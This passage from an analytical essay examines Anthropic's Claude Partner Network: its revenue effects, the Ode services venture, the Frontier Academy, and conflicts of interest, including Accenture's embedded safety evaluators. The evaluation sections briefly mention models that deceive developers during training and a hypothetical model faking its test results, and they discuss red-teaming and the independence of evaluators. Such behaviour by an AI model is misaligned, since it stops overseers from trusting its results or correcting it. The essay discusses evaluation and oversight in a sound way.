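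The number of certified people then grew at least fourfold in the third quarter, but Anthropic's revenue growth slowed. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, up 47 percent from the second quarter. Revenue had grown about 144 percent in the second quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but without them growth would still have been only about 52 percent.

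This doesn't show that the program failed, either. Someone certified in September could hardly have affected third-quarter revenue, and the program may have kept growth from slowing further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives other reasons for the slowdown. He thinks Claude's models had fallen behind in practical quality, users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, which is also when many newly certified consultants would finish their first projects.

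Anthropic also released new models and changed their prices. Claude Code, which programmers can adopt without a consultant, was selling well before the program launched. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through cloud marketplaces, with or without a consultant's help.

The June and July announcements and the S-1's passage on the network don't include revenue from customers whose systems a services partner installed, a figure that would help measure the program's results. The $2.7 billion increase in channel partner fees isn't a substitute, because most of those fees probably went to cloud companies.

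If the earlier minimum of 1,000 customers each paid $100,000 a month for Claude, like the insurer, they would bring in $300 million a quarter, or less than 2 percent of third-quarter revenue. The partners' real share could be well above 2 percent, because the minimum leaves out most of the network and some customers spend far more than the insurer. But the program almost certainly didn't cause most of the $5.4 billion rise in revenue from the second quarter to the third. Partners would have needed about 18,000 new customers spending as much as the insurer to account for all of it, and Anthropic had only about 11,900 customers that spent even $100,000 over a full year.

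### What evidence would settle the question?

Anthropic could start by comparing customers that used a partner with customers that didn't. Suppose 100 insurers with a partner spend an average of $1.2 million a year on Claude, and 100 without one spend an average of $800,000. The extra $400,000 might come from the partners' work or from differences in the insurers' size. Large insurers are more likely to hire consultants, and they have more claims for Claude to read, so they might have spent more even without a partner.

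A fairer comparison would match companies by industry, size, type of project and previous spending on Claude. Anthropic could then compare how long their projects took to reach daily use and how many the companies abandoned. It would have to record each project at the start, because a list made a year later would probably leave out many of the failures.

Client spending alone could be a misleading measure, because a partner that makes a system more efficient lowers the client's bill. Trace3, for example, helps clients manage their AI spending.

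Even a good comparison of this kind would measure the value of having a partner, not the value of the program. Accenture and Deloitte had agreements with Anthropic before March and would probably have installed Claude for clients without the network. To measure the program's effect, Anthropic would have to compare similar firms or projects with and without its support.

The $100 million gives Anthropic a way to do that. In August, Corfield told Millward that the company was using the money for things like proofs of concept and a customer investment fund. If 200 proposed projects qualified for $50,000 each but Anthropic had set aside only enough for 100, it could choose the 100 by lottery and check all 200 a year later. Because the choice would be random, the funded and unfunded projects should be similar in other ways.

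If 60 of the funded projects were in daily use, compared with 45 of the others, the $5 million would have produced about 15 extra working systems, at roughly $333,000 each. An insurer paying $100,000 a month for Claude would bring in that much in less than four months. With only 100 projects in each group, a gap of 15 could be partly luck, so Anthropic would want to repeat the test. Its sales staff might object to deciding by lottery whether to fund a promising project, but they could fund the few they cared about most and draw lots for the rest.

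## Where do Anthropic's interests conflict with those of its partners and customers?

Anthropic helped found a company that competes with its partners for installation work. Its ranking scheme also gives consultants a reason to recommend Claude when another model might suit the customer better. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture, which makes money by installing Claude, to evaluate the safety of its models. This is the most serious conflict because the public has little way to check an evaluation that takes place inside Anthropic, while partners can look for other work and customers can test a consultant's advice.

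### Ode, Anthropic's services company

In May 2026, two months after opening the partner network, Anthropic announced that it was forming its own services company. The company, set up with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, launched in July as Ode. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) puts the venture at $1.5 billion, 15 times Anthropic's initial commitment to the partner network. The other backers include Goldman Sachs, Apollo Global Management, Sequoia Capital and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, according to *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026).

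Ode sends small teams of senior engineers into large companies to find work that AI could do and build systems for it. A Blackstone executive called the engineers special forces rather than an army. They use Claude where it fits the job and rivals' models where it doesn't. *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios* (Dina, 2026) reports that Ode had roughly 100 engineers before the purchase, more than half of them former startup founders.

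Ode grew out of Fractional AI, a consultancy it acquired in May, and Fractional's co-founders now run Ode. Fractional had been working with OpenAI for eleven months and ended that partnership when the deal closed. In August, Ode bought Casper Studios, which sets up Claude inside software that a client's staff already use. Ode didn't disclose the price. The two firms had already worked together for Sphera, a software company, and Ode says they reduced bottlenecks from slow operational tasks there by 70 percent.

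Casper was also a member of the Claude Partner Network and had announced in June that it had reached Select rank. By the end of August, a small consultancy that had competed with Casper for clients in June was competing with a company Anthropic had helped to found.

### Does Ode take work from partners?

Corfield told Millward that Anthropic's investment in engineers who work inside customers' organizations doesn't take anything away from partners. He said Anthropic was "a small organization from a head count perspective" and that its goal was to grow through partners.

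Ode's size supports him for now. If each project took four engineers four months, like the insurer's project described earlier, 100 engineers could finish about 75 projects a year, fewer than one for every 150 of Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers. But partners could lose more than that suggests, because Ode is looking for large companies with difficult problems, whose projects pay best.

Anthropic also has little to gain from steering a particular customer to Ode. Suppose Ode won the insurer's $500,000 job and made a $100,000 profit, and Anthropic owned a third of Ode. Anthropic's share of the profit would be about $33,000. It would receive $1.2 million a year for the insurer's use of Claude whichever firm did the installation. It would be foolish to gain $33,000 by driving away partners who bring in that much revenue.

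Ode's managers have a different interest because their company earns its money from installations. Dina reports that chief executive Chris Taylor thinks Ode could eventually be worth a trillion dollars if it is run well. To reach that value, Ode would have to take on more than 75 projects a year.

Tony Olzak of Trace3 sees engineers from vendors such as Anthropic as a source of business rather than a threat, and told Millward they are "a demand driver" for the whole channel. They help a customer build its first few systems, and the customer then needs a firm like Trace3 to extend them across the business and combine them with other companies' products. If Ode taught Claude to read claims for the insurer's car division, for example, Trace3 might be hired to do the same for home, travel and health insurance.

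This probably happens quite often, but there are two reasons to discount Olzak's view. Apollo's funds bought Trace3 in 2025, and Apollo also backs Ode, so Trace3's owner can profit whichever firm gets the work. The purchase of Casper also weakens his argument. Dina says Ode builds custom systems for the hardest problems and Casper does the "volume work" of spreading AI through an organization, which is close to the later work Olzak expects partners to get.

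Ode may also be able to offer terms that smaller firms can't. By November it was trying to charge clients for results, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*, which reports that such ventures are still working out how to price their work and hire enough engineers. An insurer would rather pay a share of its savings next year than $500,000 now. A 40-person firm would struggle to match that offer, because it would have to pay four consultants for months before receiving anything, and might receive nothing if the project failed.

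Anthropic plans to extend the model to Europe by backing a consultancy with Hg, a London private equity firm, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). The consultancy should open by the end of 2026, with offices in London and Berlin. It will mainly pursue companies that sell software to businesses, but will also work for companies that Hg owns. Independent consultants may struggle to win Hg's companies as clients once Hg has a consultancy to recommend.

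Partners can't avoid this kind of competition by changing vendors. OpenAI started its own deployment company with private equity firms in May, and Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce have also invested in engineers who work with customers. All of them say these teams complement their partners.

Anthropic could reassure its partners with a clear rule about who gets a customer that both want. If the network's deal protection also covered Ode and the European venture, a partner could tell Anthropic about a promising client without worrying that Ode would call the client first.

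### The Claude Frontier Academy

The Claude Frontier Academy, Anthropic's other large investment in deployment work, trains people who stay with their own employers. It launched on October 2, 2026, and aims to train 10,000 Frontier Deployed Engineers by the end of 2027. The first groups include engineers from the consulting firms Accenture, Bain, Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey, according to Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026). They also include engineers from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Morgan Stanley and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which are customers for the kind of work that consulting firms sell.

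Employers nominate senior software engineers who still write code, and each nominee needs a specific Claude project to lead. According to Millward, the engineers spend three days with Anthropic's staff and licensed instructors, practicing on simulated installations, and on the fourth day they take a graded practical test on a scenario they haven't seen. They then spend 12 weeks leading a real project at their own organization, with support from Anthropic's engineers, and can earn a badge by passing a final assessment. Anthropic expects to award the first badges in early 2027.

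The residency is a much better test of whether someone can install Claude than the multiple-choice certifications, because a resident has to get a system through a security review at a real company.

Corfield told Millward that the $100 million would go into the residency. If the money pays for only those 10,000 engineers, it comes to $10,000 each. That could cover four days of teaching and some of an Anthropic engineer's time, but not a senior engineer's salary for 12 weeks. Employers almost certainly pay the salaries, since the residents remain their employees and work on their projects, but Anthropic's published description of the residency doesn't confirm this.

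A consulting firm that charges $1,500 a day for an engineer gives up $6,000 in fees by sending one to the four days in person. The 12 weeks of project work could cost another $90,000 if the firm can't bill a client for it, or very little if it can. A bank gives up less, because its engineer spends the 12 weeks on a system the bank wanted anyway.

Anthropic should profit from this arrangement. If 84 of the 10,000 projects (fewer than 1%) each led to a system that used as much Claude as the insurer's, they would bring in more than $100 million a year, before the cost of running Claude.

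The Academy eases the conflict with partners by helping their engineers do the difficult work that Ode does, and Anthropic says the residency is open to small specialist firms as well as global ones. But the Academy also teaches partners' clients to do this work themselves, which makes the conflict worse. If the insurer had three trained engineers of its own, it might hire Infosys for the first project and do the next two itself, saving $1 million in fees. Corfield acknowledged that the residency "isn't just focused on our partners".

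The Academy probably helps large consulting firms on balance, since they get places in the first groups and their biggest clients will still need more people than those clients can train themselves. A small firm that depends on follow-up work is at greater risk. It might also lose its newly trained engineers, because a public badge would make them easy for Ode to find and hire. Customers gain the most, since they can do more of the work themselves and better judge the work they pay for.

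### Can a consultant with a Claude rank give neutral advice?

A consulting firm's rank in the Claude Partner Network depends partly on how many customers it has put into production with Claude. This gives the firm a reason to recommend Claude to customers that haven't yet chosen a model and need impartial advice.

Suppose a firm has 14 of the 15 such customers it needs for Preferred rank and has met every other requirement. The insurer asks the firm which model should read its claims. Claude would cost $100,000 a month, and a rival's model would do the job equally well for $70,000. If the firm recommends Claude, the insurer pays $360,000 more each year and the firm gets its promotion. This can happen without the consultant lying, because a team that has spent months learning Claude may honestly believe it is the safer choice.

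The large firms handle this mainly by working with several vendors. Patrick Pugh of PwC told Millward that the firm was being "deliberate in what we're doing with both" Anthropic and OpenAI, and had built up its teams. Accenture also works with both companies, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

Working with both vendors helps, because a firm that earns about the same from installing either model can recommend the better one without losing income. But the firm may still be biased against the cheapest options. Both vendors want the customer to buy an expensive model from a leading laboratory, and neither rewards the firm for suggesting a cheap model whose weights anyone can download, or for pointing out that an ordinary program could sort the mail.

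PwC is giving its own staff Claude Code and Cowork, starting with its US teams, according to Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026). Using these tools every day could also bias their advice toward Claude, whatever PwC's policy is.

Pugh also wants clients to have such a smooth experience that "they're not quite sure who is a PwC professional" and who works for the vendor. He said this depends on complementary skills and clear roles. Making the two hard to tell apart may help a project run better once the client has chosen a model, but it is a bad idea before then. If someone in the meeting suggests that Claude should check every claim twice, the insurer's bill could double, so the insurer should know whether the suggestion came from its own adviser or from an employee of the vendor that bills it.

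PwC has publicized both alliances, but any payments involved are harder for clients to discover. A consulting firm might receive referral fees, marketing funds or help paying for a trial, and Pugh's published comments don't cover whether PwC receives any of these or what it tells clients about them. A firm that publicizes an alliance won't necessarily volunteer this information.

Some smaller firms openly prefer Claude. Trace3 sells a service called "Your Path to Claude with Trace3", which includes working out where in a business Claude would be most valuable. Olzak told Millward that the firm was "hurtling toward a very aggressive progression" through Anthropic's partner program. There is nothing wrong with selling this service to customers who have already chosen Claude, as those who ask for it presumably have. But it is designed to find uses for Claude, so a customer who is still comparing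 models needs a different kind of study.

The insurer can protect itself fairly cheaply. It could have two models summarize the same 500 old claims, remove the models' names and ask its claims staff to score the summaries. If that took a consultant ten days at $1,500 a day, it would cost $15,000, much less than the $360,000 a year at stake in the example. The insurer could also hire one firm to choose the model and another to install it. At the least, it should ask the consultant to state in writing what the firm receives from each vendor and how close it is to its next rank.

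### Accenture's evaluators inside Anthropic

An insurer can test how well Claude reads claims, but it has to rely on Anthropic, or on someone to whom Anthropic gives access, to find out whether a new model tried to deceive its developers during training.

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would put evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its evaluators will red-team models, which means attacking them on purpose to find ways they can fail. They will also test safeguards against misuse and assess alignment, which is broadly whether a model does what its developers intend.

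Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises Accenture's evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Outside evaluators today usually see a model shortly before or after its release. Accenture's evaluators will be able to observe a model during training, follow decisions about releasing it and question the staff involved. They can also report incidents and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. For example, if a team found in March that a model sometimes faked its test results, an embedded evaluator could ask in April what the team had done about it, while an outsider who received the finished model in June might never learn of the problem.

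Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) adds the two amounts in its headline. Anthropic's minimum averages $200 million a year, twice the partner network's 2026 budget.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. For now it will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

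### Is the fee or the sales business the bigger problem?

Anthropic's concession about funding is welcome, but Accenture's business of installing Claude is probably a larger source of bias. Even if Accenture received the whole $200 million, that would be only 0.3 percent of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture also has Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code, and it advertises to clients a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and a cybersecurity product launched jointly with Anthropic.

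By a rough estimate, that business could be worth about $1 billion a year to Accenture, which agreed to train about 30,000 people on Claude. This assumes that a tenth of their working time goes to Claude projects and that clients pay $1,500 per person per day. Even half that amount would be more than twice the $200 million.

Suppose the evaluators find a fault that could delay a new model by three months, and Accenture's consultants have already promised the model to clients. A manager could pressure the evaluators without ordering them to keep quiet, just by asking whether the fault is really serious enough to report. The evaluators would know which answer their colleagues preferred.

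Accenture has reasons to resist this kind of pressure. Its clients would be angry if a model it had evaluated caused serious harm, and it could still sell them OpenAI's models if Claude were delayed. But Anthropic is giving employee-level access to people whose company also works with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so it needs strict rules about what they can tell their colleagues. Those rules would also help keep evaluation separate from sales.

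Faculty leads the work, which provides some separation because its evaluators don't have to be the people who sell Claude. But Accenture receives both Faculty's profits and the Claude consulting fees. Without outside standards, any stronger separation depends on the terms Anthropic and Accenture agree on. Those terms should bar Accenture from linking evaluators' pay or promotion to its sales of Claude, and let evaluators publish a serious finding without approval from either company's sales executives. Accenture's consultants also shouldn't use the evaluations as a selling point.

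### How the rules for financial auditors compare

Companies pay for their own financial audits, so payment by Anthropic doesn't by itself disqualify Accenture. Regulators manage this conflict of interest by limiting what else an auditor can do for the same client. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditor of a public company from keeping the client's books or designing its financial systems, among other services. The partner in charge of the audit must hand it over after five years, and a public board inspects the auditing firms.

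The securities regulator also forbids auditors from going into business with the companies they audit. EY broke this rule with PeopleSoft, a software company it audited in the 1990s. The two companies sold a product together, and EY's consultants earned fees by installing PeopleSoft's software for clients. In 2004 a judge at the regulator barred EY from taking on new public companies as audit clients for six months.

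Accenture is in a similar position. It has a joint business group with Anthropic that has its own sales plans, and its consultants earn fees by installing Claude. If Accenture were an auditing firm, independence rules would almost certainly bar it from auditing Anthropic's accounts. Those rules don't apply to safety evaluations, and Accenture breaks no law by doing them. But it would be strange to demand less independence from safety evaluators than from financial auditors.

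The comparison is imperfect because auditors work to detailed accounting standards that took decades to develop. An auditor who approves false revenue can be shown to have broken a rule, but two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a model's behavior in a test is alarming. Independence therefore matters more for evaluators, because outsiders have less to check their judgment against.

### The case for an evaluator that deploys AI

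Anthropic argues, with some justification, that Accenture will be a better evaluator because it knows how businesses use AI in practice. A researcher might test whether Claude refuses to reveal a patient's records when asked directly. But a consultant who has installed Claude at ten insurers may know that claims staff stop reading the summaries carefully after a few weeks, or that somebody usually gives the system permission to change records it only needs to read. An evaluator who knows about those habits can test what happens when Claude makes a mistake and nobody is watching closely.

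Accenture also has the staff and money to do this at a large scale. A charity would struggle to put dozens of experienced people inside several AI companies for years.

Deployment experience helps with testing safeguards in realistic conditions, but it helps much less with judging whether a model behaved deceptively during training, which most consultants have never had to do. Anthropic could also get that experience without most of the conflict of interest, by hiring people who used to install Claude and no longer profit from it, or by having Accenture help design the tests while someone else interprets the results.

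Some evaluators already have no Claude consulting business to protect. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is funded by donations. Its supporters include foundations, pooled funds and the AI Security Institute, part of the British government. So the kinds of funding that Anthropic says it would prefer exist, though probably not yet on the scale of $200 million a year. On September 22, four days after the Accenture announcement, METR published a summary of its independent evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

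METR isn't completely independent of the companies either. It relies on them for access to their models, which they let it use for free in its research. A company that disliked its findings could make that access harder. Still, METR doesn't lose consulting fees when a model's release is delayed.

Stanciuc describes Accenture as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, so there could be others. Anthropic could give the same access to an organization that doesn't sell Claude and have it repeat a sample of Accenture's tests. If the two evaluators disagreed about whether a model was ready for release, both could publish their reasons before Anthropic decided.
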